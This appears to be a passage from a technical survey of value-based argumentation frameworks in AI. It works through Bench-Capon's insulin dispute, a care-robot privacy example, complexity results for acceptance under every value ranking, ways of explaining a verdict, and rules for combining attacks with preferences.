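Bench-Capon tests the method on a moral dispute between two legal scholars, Jules Coleman and George Christie. Hal, who is diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident that is not his fault. Before falling into a coma, he rushes to the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. She is out, so he goes in and uses some of her insulin. The questions are whether Hal was justified and whether he owes Carla compensation.

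| Argument | Content | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hal is justified, because a person may use another's property to save their own life. | life | E |
| B | It is wrong to infringe another person's property rights. | property | A |
| C | If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights. | property | B, F |
| D | Hal should be allowed to take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay, because no one should die of poverty. | life | C |
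| E | Poverty is no defence for theft. | property | D |
| F | Hal is endangering Carla's life. | life | A |
| G | Carla has plenty of insulin. | truth | F, H |
| H | Carla does not have plenty of insulin. | truth | G |

Bench-Capon adds these arguments in stages, and the verdicts change as the dispute grows.

| Arguments in the dispute | Life over property | Property over life |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | {A, C} | {A, C} |
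| A to D | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} |
| A to E | {A, B, D} | {A, C, E} |
| A to F | {B, D, E, F} | {A, C, E} |
| A to G | {A, B, D, G} | {A, C, E, G} |
| A to H, accepting G | {A, B, D, G} | {A, C, E, G} |
| A to H, accepting H | {B, D, E, F, H} | {A, C, E, H} |

Arguments A, B and C represent Coleman's view that Hal may take the insulin but must compensate Carla. This view holds whether life or property is ranked first. Christie does not want to insist on compensation and adds D. In an ordinary framework, the graph would be D → C → B → A, whose only preferred extension is {B, D}, so A, the argument that Hal was justified, would be rejected. In the VAF, an audience that puts life first deletes the attack from B to A and accepts both arguments, concluding that Hal was justified even though he infringed Carla's property rights. An audience that puts property first deletes the attack from D to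 C instead, and still expects Hal to pay.

Argument E is an attempt to bring compensation back, but it makes no difference to anyone who puts life first. For them, A defeats E, and E's attack on D would fail anyway. Christie's opponent needs an argument based on life and so turns to F, the danger to Carla.

With F in the dispute, the life-first audience deletes three attacks: B → A, C → F and E → D. Two separate chains remain:

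F → A → E

D → C → B

The preferred extension is {B, D, E, F}, so Hal was not justified. The property-first audience deletes the attacks D → C and A → E. This leaves C and E with no attackers, so the audience accepts them. C defeats B and F, the only arguments against A, and E defeats D. The result is {A, C, E}, so Hal was justified but must compensate Carla.

Oddly, the argument that Hal may save his own life now fails for those who put life first and survives for those who put property first. This is partly reasonable, because Carla's life is at stake too. But the result also depends on labelling C, the compensation argument, only with property, which is questionable. Compensation answers F because it allows Carla to replace her insulin, which protects her life. Since each argument gets only one value, the life-first audience disregards C's reply to F. A designer could avoid this by splitting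 C into two arguments, one about Carla's rights and one about her life.

In most versions of the story, Hal checks Carla's supply before taking anything, and argument G represents this. Because G is a fact, it defeats F under both rankings, so A survives for both audiences. They still disagree about compensation.

Argument H makes Carla's supply uncertain again. G and H attack each other and both have the value truth, so each ranking now has two preferred extensions. The property-first audience accepts A in both, but the life-first audience accepts A only in the one containing G. Bench-Capon omits E from the life-first extension containing H, but E belongs there because its only attacker, A, is defeated by F. In his account of persuasion, the person who needs persuading may settle an uncertain fact however suits them. Anyone who wants to convince a life-first audience that Hal was justified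 must therefore first establish that Carla had enough insulin.

The verdict depends heavily on how the modeller divides the dispute into arguments. In the 2002 version, Bench-Capon used six arguments and the same two values, and the argument that Hal was justified failed under both rankings. One reason is that the 2002 version included the duty to compensate in an objection to Hal's conduct, while the later version makes compensation a separate argument that answers the objection. For someone who puts property first, both versions give much the same practical advice, which is that Hal may take the insulin if he compensates for the loss. But a system that reported only whether it had accepted "Hal is justified" would give opposite answers for the two versions.

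Bench-Capon and colleagues later reanalysed the case with twelve arguments and separate values for Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth. This allows an audience to favour one person over the other, which is impossible when both lives count as the single value "life". If Hal has no money, Coleman's conclusion that he should leave the insulin alone suits audiences that put Carla's life above Hal's wealth, and Christie's conclusion that he should take it suits audiences that put Hal's life above Carla's wealth. Bench-Capon and colleagues infer that the two scholars differ over whose interests to favour. But the two preferences are compatible, and three of the five audiences in the paper hold both. In the analysis, Coleman also assumes that Carla has no money and Christie assumes that she does, so part of their disagreement may be about a fact.

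### Limits on what a ranking can express

The attack from F to A succeeds for every audience, even one that cares far more about property than about life, because both arguments promote the same value. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) note more generally in *Choosing the Lens* that an audience can rerank values but cannot switch them off. Ranking life last weakens the arguments that promote it against arguments for other values, but their attacks on one another still succeed.

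In a second paper, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, work out exactly which patterns of successful and failed attacks a ranking can produce. Suppose someone marks every attack in a graph as a success or a failure. Value labels and a ranking can reproduce these marks if, and only if, one can sort the arguments into groups, one for each value, that meet four conditions:

- Every attack within a group succeeds.
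- All the attacks from one group to another succeed, or they all fail.
- If attacks run in both directions between two groups, they succeed in one direction and fail in the other.
- The preferences that these results imply do not form a circle, such as safety over autonomy, autonomy over privacy and privacy over safety.

The second condition rules out some ordinary judgements. Many people would override a patient's wish for privacy if the patient had skipped a heart drug, but not a vitamin tablet. If both reasons for telling the doctor are assigned the value safety and both requests for privacy are assigned the value autonomy, no single ranking can reproduce this judgement. The designer would have to divide safety into narrower values, such as survival and general health, or use a different ranking for each case.

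Sadowski and Chudziak also measured how often random patterns meet the conditions. With three arguments, some choice of labels and ranking could reproduce about 55% of the patterns. The share fell to 20% with four arguments and 4% with five. When the same labels had to work in two situations, even though the ranking could change between them, the share for five arguments dropped to 0.003%. Sadowski and Chudziak do not extend these figures to real disputes, which are not random. A dispute in which people reason from a few shared values should fit a ranking much more often.

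## Verdicts that hold under every ranking, and how hard they are to compute

The care robot tells the doctor about the missed pill if safety ranks above autonomy, and keeps it private if the order is reversed. Under both rankings, it accepts argument d (an on-call line answers within the hour) and rejects argument c (the doctor cannot act before tomorrow). People who rank values differently can therefore still agree about some arguments, and debating the ranking would not change their minds about those.

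### Objective, subjective and indefensible arguments

Bench-Capon sorts arguments by the audiences that accept them. An argument is objectively acceptable if it belongs to every preferred extension of every audience under consideration. It is subjectively acceptable if it belongs to at least one preferred extension of at least one audience. An argument that belongs to no preferred extension of any audience is indefensible.

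Under these definitions, every objectively acceptable argument is also subjectively acceptable. In *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems*, Dunne and Bench-Capon use "subjectively acceptable" more narrowly, for arguments that some audiences accept and others reject. The table marks these arguments as "subjective only".

| Argument | With the on-call line (d) | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| a: tell the doctor | subjective only | indefensible |
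| b: keep it private | subjective only | objective |
| c: the doctor cannot act before tomorrow | indefensible | objective |
| d: an on-call line answers within the hour | objective | not in the graph |

Without the on-call line, the patient and the doctor have no reason to argue about safety and autonomy. Adding d changes the status of the other three arguments and makes the decision depend on the ranking.

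An argument is objectively acceptable if no ranking under consideration would lead anyone to reject it, whether or not it is true. The verdict therefore depends on which rankings are considered. The table assumes that every audience puts truth first. If the audiences included wishful thinkers who put safety above both truth and autonomy, b would no longer be objectively acceptable without the on-call line.

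Objective acceptance also differs from sceptical acceptance, which requires an argument to belong to every preferred extension of a framework without values. Suppose someone proposes telling the patient's daughter instead of the doctor. One objection, based on autonomy, is that the patient asked for privacy. Another, based on safety, is that the daughter has no medical training. The reply to the autonomy objection is based on safety, and the reply to the safety objection is based on autonomy. In a framework without values both replies succeed, so the compromise is sceptically accepted. But whichever of the two values an audience ranks first, it disregards the reply to the objection based on that value, so no audience accepts the compromise. Bench-Capon and colleagues use a graph of this kind to prove that an argument can be sceptically acceptable and yet indefensible once values are added.

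### A cycle in which one argument always survives

The reverse can also happen. In a plain framework, three arguments that attack one another in a circle leave nothing to accept. But if two of them share a value and the third has a different one, every audience that ranks the two values accepts the third. Dunne and Bench-Capon's version of the insulin case contains such a cycle:

- Need (life): Hal may take the insulin because he will otherwise die, whereas the threat to Carla is only potential.
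- Ownership (property): Hal must not take the insulin because it belongs to Carla.
- Replacement (property): Hal must replace the insulin once the emergency is over.

replacement → ownership → need → replacement

Replacement attacks ownership because Hal can take the insulin and still respect Carla's property by replacing it. Need attacks replacement because Hal would be right to save his life even if he could never replace the insulin, so he cannot be strictly obliged to replace it.

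If life ranks above property, the attack from ownership to need fails. Need has no other attacker, so the audience accepts it. Need defeats replacement, the only attacker of ownership, so the audience accepts ownership too. The preferred extension is {need, ownership}, so Hal may take the insulin even though it is Carla's.

If property ranks above life, the attack from need to replacement fails. The audience therefore accepts replacement, which defeats ownership. Every attacker of need is then defeated, so the preferred extension is {need, replacement}, which means Hal may take the insulin but must replace it.

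The same reasoning works for any cycle of this shape. If the third argument has the higher value, its only attacker cannot defeat it. If it has the lower value, it cannot defeat the next argument in the cycle, which then defeats the third argument's attacker.

Dunne and Bench-Capon include a fourth argument, that Hal should not take the insulin because doing so may endanger Carla's life. The Need argument attacks it, and both are based on the value of life, so the attack succeeds under every ranking of values and the fourth argument is indefensible. In Bench-Capon's 2002 version, the argument for Hal was indefensible instead.

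Bench-Capon extends the result to larger cycles. Any cycle with an odd number of arguments and exactly two values contains at least one objectively acceptable argument. In a cycle of four arguments with two values, if each value belongs to two adjacent arguments, two of the four are objectively acceptable and two are indefensible. If the values alternate, or three arguments share one value, the acceptability of all four depends on the ranking.

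These results depend on arguments sharing values. If every argument had its own value and audiences could rank the values in any order, then for any attacked argument, some audience would rank the attacker's value first. For that audience, nothing could defeat the attacker, so the attacked argument would be rejected. Only arguments without attackers would be objectively acceptable.

### Why a total ranking gives exactly one verdict

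A ranking is total if, for any two different values, it places one above the other. If every cycle of attacks includes arguments with at least two different values, every audience with a total ranking has exactly one preferred extension, which is not empty.

The proof has two parts. The first, which follows Dunne, in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation*, shows that no cycle remains after one deletes the failed attacks. Suppose that one did:

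x₁ → x₂ → … → xₙ → x₁

All these attacks succeed, so the audience never prefers the target's value to the attacker's. Because the ranking is total, the attacker's value must be either the same as the target's or higher. Writing ≥ for "the same as or higher than" gives:

val(x₁) ≥ val(x₂) ≥ … ≥ val(xₙ) ≥ val(x₁)

The sequence never rises and ends where it began, so it cannot fall either. All the arguments must have the same value, which contradicts the assumption that there are no single-valued cycles.

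The second part shows that a finite graph without cycles leaves no choice about what to accept:

1. At least one argument has no attackers. Otherwise one could trace attackers backwards for ever, and in a finite graph this would eventually mean returning to an earlier argument, which would be a cycle.
2. Every preferred extension must include all the arguments without attackers, and must exclude the arguments they defeat.
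3. Remove both groups. The remaining graph has no cycles either, so one can repeat the process until no arguments are left.

Every step is forced, so there is only one preferred extension, and it includes every argument accepted in the first round. It is also stable, because its members defeat every argument outside it.

The first part would fail without a total ranking. An audience with no view on safety and autonomy does not prefer autonomy to safety, but it does not rank safety at least as high either. Both attacks between a and b then succeed, so the care robot again has two preferred extensions. Bench-Capon's original theorem does not state that the ranking must be total, although his definitions allow an audience to leave values unranked. Bench-Capon and colleagues later restricted the result to total rankings, which they call "specific audiences", because partial rankings do not guarantee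 a single verdict.

### What it costs to check every ranking

The proof also provides a method of calculation. Dunne and Bench-Capon state that, for one total ranking, the number of steps is proportional to the number of arguments plus attacks, so even a large graph takes little time.

Checking every ranking is another matter, because k values have k! (k factorial) possible rankings. Three values have six, which one can still list by hand. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* uses a dispute about a city development project, with two arguments about sustainability (s₁ and s₂), two about economics (e₁ and e₂) and two about traffic (t₁ and t₂). The attacks are:

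s₂ → s₁, s₁ → e₂, s₁ → t₁, e₁ → e₂, e₂ → s₂, t₂ → e₁

| Ranking, highest first | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|
| sustainability, economics, traffic | s₂, e₁, t₁, t₂ |
| sustainability, traffic, economics | s₂, e₂, t₁, t₂ |
| economics, sustainability, traffic | s₂, e₁, t₁, t₂ |
| economics, traffic, sustainability | s₂, e₁, t₁, t₂ |
| traffic, sustainability, economics | s₂, e₂, t₁, t₂ |
| traffic, economics, sustainability | s₁, e₂, t₁, t₂ |

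Both traffic arguments are objectively acceptable. Nothing attacks t₂. The argument s₁ attacks t₁, but the only audience that accepts s₁ ranks traffic first, and for that audience the attack fails.

Ten values have 3,628,800 rankings. Checking them all at one millisecond each would take about an hour. Fifteen values, a number Dunne considers realistic, have about 1.3 trillion rankings, which would take 41 years to check at the same rate.

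A better method is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is objectively acceptable is coNP-complete. A single ranking is enough to prove that an argument is subjectively acceptable, and checking that ranking is easy, but finding it is hard. A single ranking is also enough to prove that an argument is not objectively acceptable.

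Dunne and Bench-Capon's proof translates a known hard problem into a VAF. The problem is to make variables true or false so that every clause of a formula holds, where each clause is three conditions joined by "or". Each variable gets a pair of values, and ranking the first above the second stands for making the variable true. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks a target argument, and the arguments for the variables attack the clauses they satisfy. Some audience accepts the target exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies the formula, so a fast test for subjective acceptance would also solve the original problem fast. For objective acceptance, they add an argument that has the target's value and that only the target attacks. Every audience accepts this argument exactly when no choice satisfies the formula.

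These results concern the worst case. Dunne and Bench-Capon point out that a real dispute, such as a court case, involves few audiences even if it involves many values. To find out what the patient, the doctor and the daughter all accept, the robot needs three calculations instead of millions. However, this is weaker than acceptance under every ranking, because a nurse with a different ranking might reject an argument that all three accept.

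Bench-Capon and colleagues also give a method that takes a complete set of accepted arguments and finds a ranking for which that set is the preferred extension, or shows that none exists. This is easy in every case, since the number of steps grows with the square of the number of arguments. For the position {a, d}, b is outside the set and a must defeat it, so safety must rank above autonomy. A full position gives the method much more information than a single argument would.

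### Graphs that are easier to check

Researchers have looked for kinds of graphs in which checking all rankings is feasible. In the table, "hard" means that subjective acceptance is still NP-complete and objective acceptance is still coNP-complete.

| Restriction | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The attacks form a binary tree, with at most three arguments per value | hard |
| At most two arguments per value | hard |
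| At most two arguments per value, and the attack graph is bipartite | polynomial time |
| The value graph is a chain | polynomial time |
| The value graph is bipartite | hard |
| The value graph has treewidth 2 | hard |
| The extended graph has bounded treewidth | linear time |

A graph is bipartite if its points split into two groups with no arrows inside either group. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, which has treewidth 1. The value graph shows which values conflict. The extended graph links two arguments if one attacks the other or they have the same value.

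The first row is surprising, because plain frameworks shaped like trees are easy to evaluate. In a VAF, moving one value up the ranking strengthens every argument that has it, so arguments on distant branches of a tree can be connected through a shared value. The extended graph includes these connections, so limiting its treewidth helps even though limiting the attack graph's treewidth does not. Every tree is bipartite, so for trees the problem becomes hard when the limit rises from two arguments per value to three.

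Verdicts that hold under every ranking are easier to find when the value graph is a chain, because the rankings can be sorted into groups that give the same verdict on a particular argument. Ten values have about 3.6 million rankings but at most about thirty such groups, so one calculation per group is enough. Many disputes will not fit this pattern. If safety, autonomy and privacy all conflict with one another, for example, the value graph is a triangle rather than a chain.

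### Explaining a verdict

The same analysis can supply an explanation of what the robot did. Suppose the robot puts safety first and tells the doctor, and the patient asks why. It could give this answer:

"I told the doctor because you missed a pill and I put safety first. The doctor was away until tomorrow, but the on-call line answers within the hour. You asked me to keep it private, and I would have if I had ranked autonomy above safety."

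The second sentence names the defending argument, d, which defeats c, an attacker of a. Bench-Capon and colleagues define a defender of an argument as one from which an even number of successful attacks leads to it. The last sentence names the two values that would change the decision if their ranking were reversed.

Without the on-call line, the robot would keep the matter private under either ranking, so its explanation should cite c (the doctor's absence) and not a ranking. A relative who objected would then know to look for another doctor instead of arguing about how much safety matters.

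For graphs with at most two arguments per value, *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* describes "certifying paths", which can serve as such explanations. In the city dispute, s₁ is attacked by s₂, which has the same value, and only e₂ can defeat s₂, so economics must rank above sustainability. But e₁ attacks e₂, and only t₂ can defeat e₁, so traffic must rank above economics. Nothing attacks t₂. The path s₁, s₂, e₂, e₁, t₂ contains the two defenders, e₂ and t₂, and gives the only ranking under which an audience accepts s₁.

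Dunne and Bench-Capon define a pair of values (v, w) as critical for an argument if some audience that ranks v above w accepts the argument, but no audience that ranks w above v does. For the care robot, (safety, autonomy) is critical for a. In the city dispute, (traffic, economics) is critical for e₂, which is accepted under exactly the three rankings that place traffic above economics. Testing whether a pair is critical is DP-complete. It combines an NP problem, finding an audience that ranks v above w and accepts the argument, with a coNP problem, showing that no audience that ranks w above v accepts it. Dunne and Bench-Capon conclude that the effort of identifying points of disagreement this way is probably "not well spent".

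An explanation for one person takes less computation. The robot can reverse each pair of neighbouring values in that person's ranking in turn and repeat the calculation, which takes only nine extra runs for ten values. However, the result applies only to that ranking. Someone who ranks traffic first, sustainability second and economics third accepts s₂, but would reject it after reversing the last two. The pair (sustainability, economics) is still not critical for s₂, because people who rank economics first also accept it. The explanation should therefore say that the reversal matters if the rest of the ranking stays the same. Sometimes no single reversal is enough to change the verdict. A person who ranks sustainability first, economics second and traffic third would have to reverse the whole ranking to accept s₁.

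Other kinds of "what if" explanation cannot be applied here directly. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) defines a counterfactual as the most similar permitted outcome in which the argument has a different status. For a diner who has chosen meat and red wine, it would be fish and red wine. This definition works only if the semantics permits several outcomes. If there are no single-valued cycles, an audience with a total ranking has only one outcome, so the counterfactual has to change the ranking or the graph instead.

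A but-for test, which removes one argument at a time to see whether the verdict changes, can also miss a reason. Suppose a night nurse could help as well, which gives the robot a second answer to c. Removing only the on-call line or only the nurse would not change the decision, so the test identifies neither as a reason. *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) shows that such explanations can leave out every accepted argument except the one being explained. The paper's alternative, based on a theory of actual causation, always includes another accepted argument if the one being explained attacks nothing.

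A similar question applies to groups. Kampik and Nieves (2025), in *Disagree and Commit*, measure how much a value contributes to disagreement by comparing the group's agreement with and without that value. One of their examples has the same structure as the care-robot graph. Three agents with different preferences reach different extensions, and the best compromise matches the least satisfied agent on only half the arguments. Without one of the two values in the mutual attack, the figure would be three quarters.

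All these explanations take the graph, the value labels and the ranking as given. They show why the robot's verdict follows from those inputs and what would change it, but not whether the inputs are right. Naming the top value does not always explain the verdict either, because an argument with that value can still lose to another argument with the same value, as Hal's did when Carla's life was also at stake. In a dispute over a bank refund, *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) puts customer protection first because of what courts usually prioritise, and the three arguments with that value win. The paper counts it as an advantage that one can see which party is favoured before considering all the arguments, but relying on the top value alone is unsafe in general.

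There may also be no ranking that accounts for what a system did, because some patterns of successful and failed attacks fit none. Sadowski and Chudziak give a test for whether a single pattern fits any ranking, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of arguments and attacks. If the robot's record of a decision fails this test, "I put safety first" cannot be the full explanation. That explanation is possible if the record passes, but the robot may still have decided in some other way.

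## When deleting an attack leaves a contradiction, and when values cannot be fully ranked

A VAF deletes every attack whose target has a higher-ranked value than the attacker. This is harmless in the care robot's graph, where the arguments for telling the doctor (a) and keeping the matter private (b) attack each other, because at least one of the two attacks always succeeds. But suppose the designer had drawn only the attack from b to a:

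d → c → a ← b

If safety ranks above autonomy, this attack fails. Nothing else attacks b, and d still defends a against c, so the preferred extension is {a, b, d}. The robot accepts both that it should tell the doctor and that it should keep the matter private.

### The objection from conflict-freeness

Amgoud and Vesic (2011), in *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, regard this as a defect of every framework that deletes attacks, including VAFs. An extension should describe a coherent position, but deleting an attack also deletes the information that the two arguments conflict. Amgoud and Vesic show that deletion works correctly when all attacks are mutual but can go wrong when some are one-way.

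Their main example uses three statements that cannot all be true. For the care robot, these could be that the patient took the pill, that the dispenser is empty if the patient took the pill, and that the dispenser is not empty. The robot is most certain of the first statement. It can argue from the other two that the patient did not take the pill, and this argument attacks the first statement. The first statement does not attack back, because it contradicts neither of the other two individually. Since the attacked statement is more certain, deletion removes the attack. One stable extension then contains both arguments, so the robot believes both that the patient took the pill and that the patient did not.

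A basic VAF avoids this contradiction because all its factual arguments have the same value, truth, so attacks between them always succeed. For VAFs, the objection therefore concerns practical arguments.

Earlier researchers deliberately allowed an argument and its attacker to be accepted together. *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-Based Argumentation* (2013), which Leila Amgoud and Claudette Cayrol first presented in 1998, counts a set as conflict-free if each member can defend itself against any attackers inside the set. A member can do this if it ranks above them. In one example, A attacks B and B attacks C, yet all three form a complete extension. Amgoud thus helped introduce the approach that the 2011 paper criticises.

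### Four ways to combine attacks with a ranking

Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, in *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, compare four "reductions", which are rules for turning attacks and preferences into defeats. Write x ≻ y if the audience ranks x's value above y's. Under all four rules, x defeats y if the following condition holds:

D(x, y): (x, y) ∈ attacks and not y ≻ x

The rules differ only in how they treat a one-way attack on a higher-ranked argument. The table applies them to the altered graph, with safety ranked above autonomy.

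| Reduction | x defeats y if | Between a and b | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | D(x, y) | no defeat | {a, b, d} |
| Reversal | D(x, y), or (y, x) ∈ attacks, (x, y) ∉ attacks and x ≻ y | a → b | {a, d} |
| Keeping | D(x, y), or (x, y) ∈ attacks and (y, x) ∉ attacks | b → a | {b, d} |
| Combination | the condition for reversal or the condition for keeping holds | a ⇄ b | {a, d} and {b, d} |

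Kaci and colleagues get the same four outcomes for a graph containing only the two conflicting arguments. If autonomy ranks above safety, the attack from b to a succeeds, and all four rules give {b, d}.

*The Effect of Preferences in Abstract Argumentation Under a Claim-Centric View* (2022) calls deletion the most common of the four rules, and it is the one VAFs use. Reversal, which comes from Amgoud and Vesic, lets a higher-ranked argument defeat any argument that attacks it. Kaci and colleagues find this too strong. In their example, a parent forbids television on a weekday evening because the child has lessons, and the child replies that the school has cancelled them. If the parent's argument ranks higher, reversal lets it defeat the child's reply, even though the parent ought to find a new reason. The example is less troubling for a VAF because the cancellation is a fact, so the child's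 argument has the value of truth and would defeat the parent's under every permitted ranking.

Keeping has the opposite weakness, since it ignores the ranking whenever an attack runs one way. Kaci and colleagues still see an advantage in it, because they want any argument that belongs to every extension to remain accepted when someone adds more preferences. That would suit a robot that learns a patient's preferences one at a time. Before anyone ranks the values, the altered graph gives {b, d}. Once safety is preferred, reversal drops b, combination gives two extensions that share only d, deletion adds a, and keeping changes nothing. Under grounded or complete semantics, keeping is the only one of the four rules that meets Kaci and colleagues' requirement and never accepts two conflicting arguments together.

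The choice of rule also affects the claim that some arguments survive every ranking. In the insulin dispute, three arguments formed a one-way cycle:

replacement → ownership → need → replacement

With deletion, Hal's need is acceptable whether life or property ranks first. With reversal, an audience that puts life first accepts only need, and one that puts property first accepts only replacement. With keeping, the cycle stays intact and no audience accepts any argument. Need is acceptable under both rankings only because deletion allows an argument and its attacker to be accepted together. Kaci and colleagues call this outcome counterintuitive in a cycle of the same shape, but it is reasonable to think that Hal may take the insulin even though it belongs to Carla.

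Someone checking a decision afterwards also needs to know which rule the system used. In *On the Existence of an Inverse Solution for Preference-Based Reductions in Argumentation*, Zaninotto, Yun and colleagues (2026) ask whether, given a graph and a verdict, any order of preference among the arguments could have produced that verdict. They show that a computer can answer this in polynomial time in most cases. Under reversal, such an order can exist only if no accepted argument attacks another, because reversal can change an attack's direction but never removes the attack. No order could therefore produce {a, b, d} under reversal, though one could under deletion. They order individual arguments, so a positive answer does not guarantee that a ranking of a few shared values would give the same verdict.

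### Whether two-way attacks answer the objection

Bench-Capon and Atkinson defend deletion by arguing that two practical arguments can conflict and still both deserve acceptance, as in their example of choosing between train and plane. Whether this defence works for the care robot depends on how b is worded. If b is "Telling the doctor would go against the patient's wishes", it is an objection, and the robot can accept it and still tell the doctor. If b is "Keep it private", it is a recommendation, which the robot cannot follow while also telling the doctor.

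Recommendations of incompatible actions should therefore attack each other. Deletion is then safe, because no extension can contain both arguments. All four rules also give the same result, since they differ only where an attack has no counter-attack. On this view, the altered graph is a modelling mistake.

One-way attacks between practical arguments remain, however, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon use them deliberately in a model of a British debate about road deaths. The government can install speed cameras or educate motorists. Both options save lives, and the arguments for them attack each other. Two objections make one-way attacks on these arguments. The first, which has the value freedom, attacks the argument for cameras on the grounds that they intrude on privacy. The second, which has the value budget, attacks the argument for education on the grounds that it costs too much.

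An audience that ranks budget first, life second and freedom third rejects education because of its cost. It accepts both the argument for cameras and the privacy objection, which Atkinson and Bench-Capon call "ineffective" because nothing defeats it but nobody acts on it. Under keeping, the privacy objection would defeat the argument for cameras, and the government would do nothing about road deaths even though the audience ranks life above freedom. Keeping is a poor choice for practical decisions because it lets any unanswered one-way objection block a proposal. Reversal would approve the cameras but reject the privacy objection. Atkinson and Bench-Capon complain that this treats a consideration one must acknowledge but not follow as a defeated argument.

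Atkinson and Bench-Capon also use ineffective objections to break ties. If life ranks above both budget and freedom, cameras and education are equally good, and they would choose education because it respects privacy. But education then overrides the objection about cost, just as cameras override the objection about privacy. The tie-break makes sense only for an audience that ranks freedom above budget.

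A system that acts on its accepted arguments must distinguish recommendations from objections, but an abstract graph does not record which arguments are which. Atkinson and Bench-Capon word the privacy objection as "we should not" install cameras, so a program that treated every accepted argument as an instruction would have two contradictory instructions.

Making every attack mutual would not work either, because it would leave the facts c and d in a tie. Amgoud and Vesic also argue against it when arguments are built from logical statements. Prakken (2013), in *Relating ways to instantiate abstract argumentation frameworks*, lets undercutting attacks, such as those from c to a and from d to c, succeed regardless of preferences, because these attacks represent exceptions to rules. Attacks on premises are more difficult because they may run one way and, in Prakken's system, fail if the target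 is stronger. A designer who extended a VAF by ranking facts by certainty could therefore bring back the contradiction about the pill.

Prakken identifies another risk in applying preferences to each attack separately. In a malpractice case, a patient claims compensation because the doctor was negligent, and the claim of negligence depends on the operation not having been risky. An argument that the operation was risky directly attacks the claim that it was not, and so also attacks the arguments for negligence and compensation built on that claim. Of the seven attacks in the abstract graph, only four are direct, and the other three duplicate them. If preferences deleted the attack on the compensation argument but not the one on the step beneath it, the framework could accept the argument for compensation while rejecting a step it depends on.

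### Arguments that serve several values, or none

Argument e is to keep the matter private so that the patient stays open about missed pills. It appeared earlier as a second argument from safety, but it also serves autonomy because it respects the patient's request. A basic VAF can label e with only one value. Splitting e into two arguments, one for each value, would satisfy the definition, but the framework would no longer show that a single reason serves both.

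Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, replace the function that gives each argument one value with a function from each value to the set of arguments that promote it. An argument can then appear in several sets or in none. For the care robot:

arg(safety) = {a, e}

arg(autonomy) = {b, e}

In a basic VAF, "safety over autonomy" means that every argument for safety ranks above every argument for autonomy. This is now impossible, because e would have to rank above itself. Kaci and van der Torre therefore offer two weaker readings:

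- At least one argument for safety ranks above every argument for autonomy.
- Every argument for safety ranks above at least one argument for autonomy.

Many orderings of the arguments can satisfy each reading, so Kaci and van der Torre add a default to each. The optimistic default, used with the first reading, gives every argument the highest rank that the stated preferences allow. The pessimistic default, used with the second, gives every argument the lowest. With its default, each reading gives exactly one ordering if the preferences are consistent.

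Arguments a and e attack each other because they recommend incompatible actions. If truth still ranks first, the optimistic method places a above both b and e, so a defeats them and the robot tells the doctor. The pessimistic method ranks a and e equally, above b. The attacks between a and e then both succeed, giving two preferred extensions, {a, d} and {b, d, e}, so the same preference for safety leaves the robot with a dilemma.

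The two methods also differ over arguments that serve none of the ranked values. With a single preference for safety over autonomy, the optimistic method would rank an unlabelled argument equal to a, and the pessimistic method would rank it equal to b. A designer who forgets a label might therefore give an argument too much weight under the optimistic method or too little under the pessimistic one. Kaci and van der Torre show that neither method always accepts more arguments than the other.

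Neither method adds values together. Argument e gains no extra strength from serving two of them, although many people would think that it should.

### Values that cannot be compared

Some people cannot say whether safety matters more to them than autonomy, and may deny that the question has an answer. Their ranking is partial. It might put truth above both values and convenience below both, but it doesn't rank safety and autonomy against each other. In the original graph, such a ranking brings back the dilemma between a and b, because only a total ranking guarantees a single preferred extension.

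A partial ranking sometimes leaves no argument to accept. Suppose three arguments attack one another in a one-way circle, and they promote safety, autonomy and privacy respectively. A total ranking would break the circle by making at least one attack fail. If the audience cannot compare any two of the three values, every attack succeeds and the only preferred extension is empty.

A partial ranking also favours the attacker when an attack runs one way. In the altered graph, where only b attacks a, an audience that does not rank safety against autonomy would accept b and reject a because the designer drew the arrow from b to a.

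Being unable to compare two values is different from thinking them equally important, although both attacks succeed in either case. If safety and autonomy were equal, anything that ranked above safety would also have to rank above autonomy. If they are incomparable, a person could rank survival above safety and still have no view on how survival compares with autonomy.

Kaci and van der Torre allow a ranking of values to be partial while someone is still working it out, but hold that it must become total when the arguments have to be compared. This suits a robot that can ask the patient another question, but not someone who has thought the matter through and still finds the values incomparable.

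### A hierarchy of values for choosing between plans

*Practical reasoning using values* (Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues, 2019) allows some values to remain incomparable and makes as much use as possible of the preferences people do state. It differs from a VAF in using arguments to settle the facts that determine which actions are possible, and then using values to choose between plans.

The arguments use defeasible logic programming, in which rules can have exceptions. When one argument attacks another, it is a "proper defeater" if it is the stronger of the two and a "blocking defeater" if neither is stronger. Two arguments that block each other leave the program undecided unless another argument resolves the conflict. In a running example about farming and water policy, monthly inspections in a dry region suggest that farmers apply fertiliser under supervision, while low spending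 on training suggests that they do not. The first argument wins because it uses more specific information, regardless of the values involved.

Teze and colleagues arrange values in a tree to compare them. General well-being divides into environmental protection and social well-being, and social well-being divides into economic development and workers' well-being. People may state preferences only between values with the same parent, because an action that serves a narrow value also serves the broader one above it. Narrower values inherit these preferences, so someone who ranks environmental protection above social well-being also ranks it above economic development and workers' well-being. Those last two remain incomparable until someone states a preference between them.

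The inheritance reduces the number of questions to ask but allows no exceptions. If a care robot's designer divided well-being into health and dignity and ranked health higher, every kind of health would outrank every kind of dignity, so giving the patient a vitamin tablet would take precedence over the patient's privacy.

A plan can promote several values, so Teze and colleagues also need a way to compare sets of values. Plan 1 subsidises fertiliser and then controls its use, which promotes economic development, workers' well-being and environmental protection. Plan 2 modernises irrigation and promotes only economic development. The only stated preference is for environmental protection over economic development. The table shows whether plan 1 is preferred to plan 2 under three of their criteria.

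| Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Every value of plan 1 ranks at least as high as every value of plan 2. | no |
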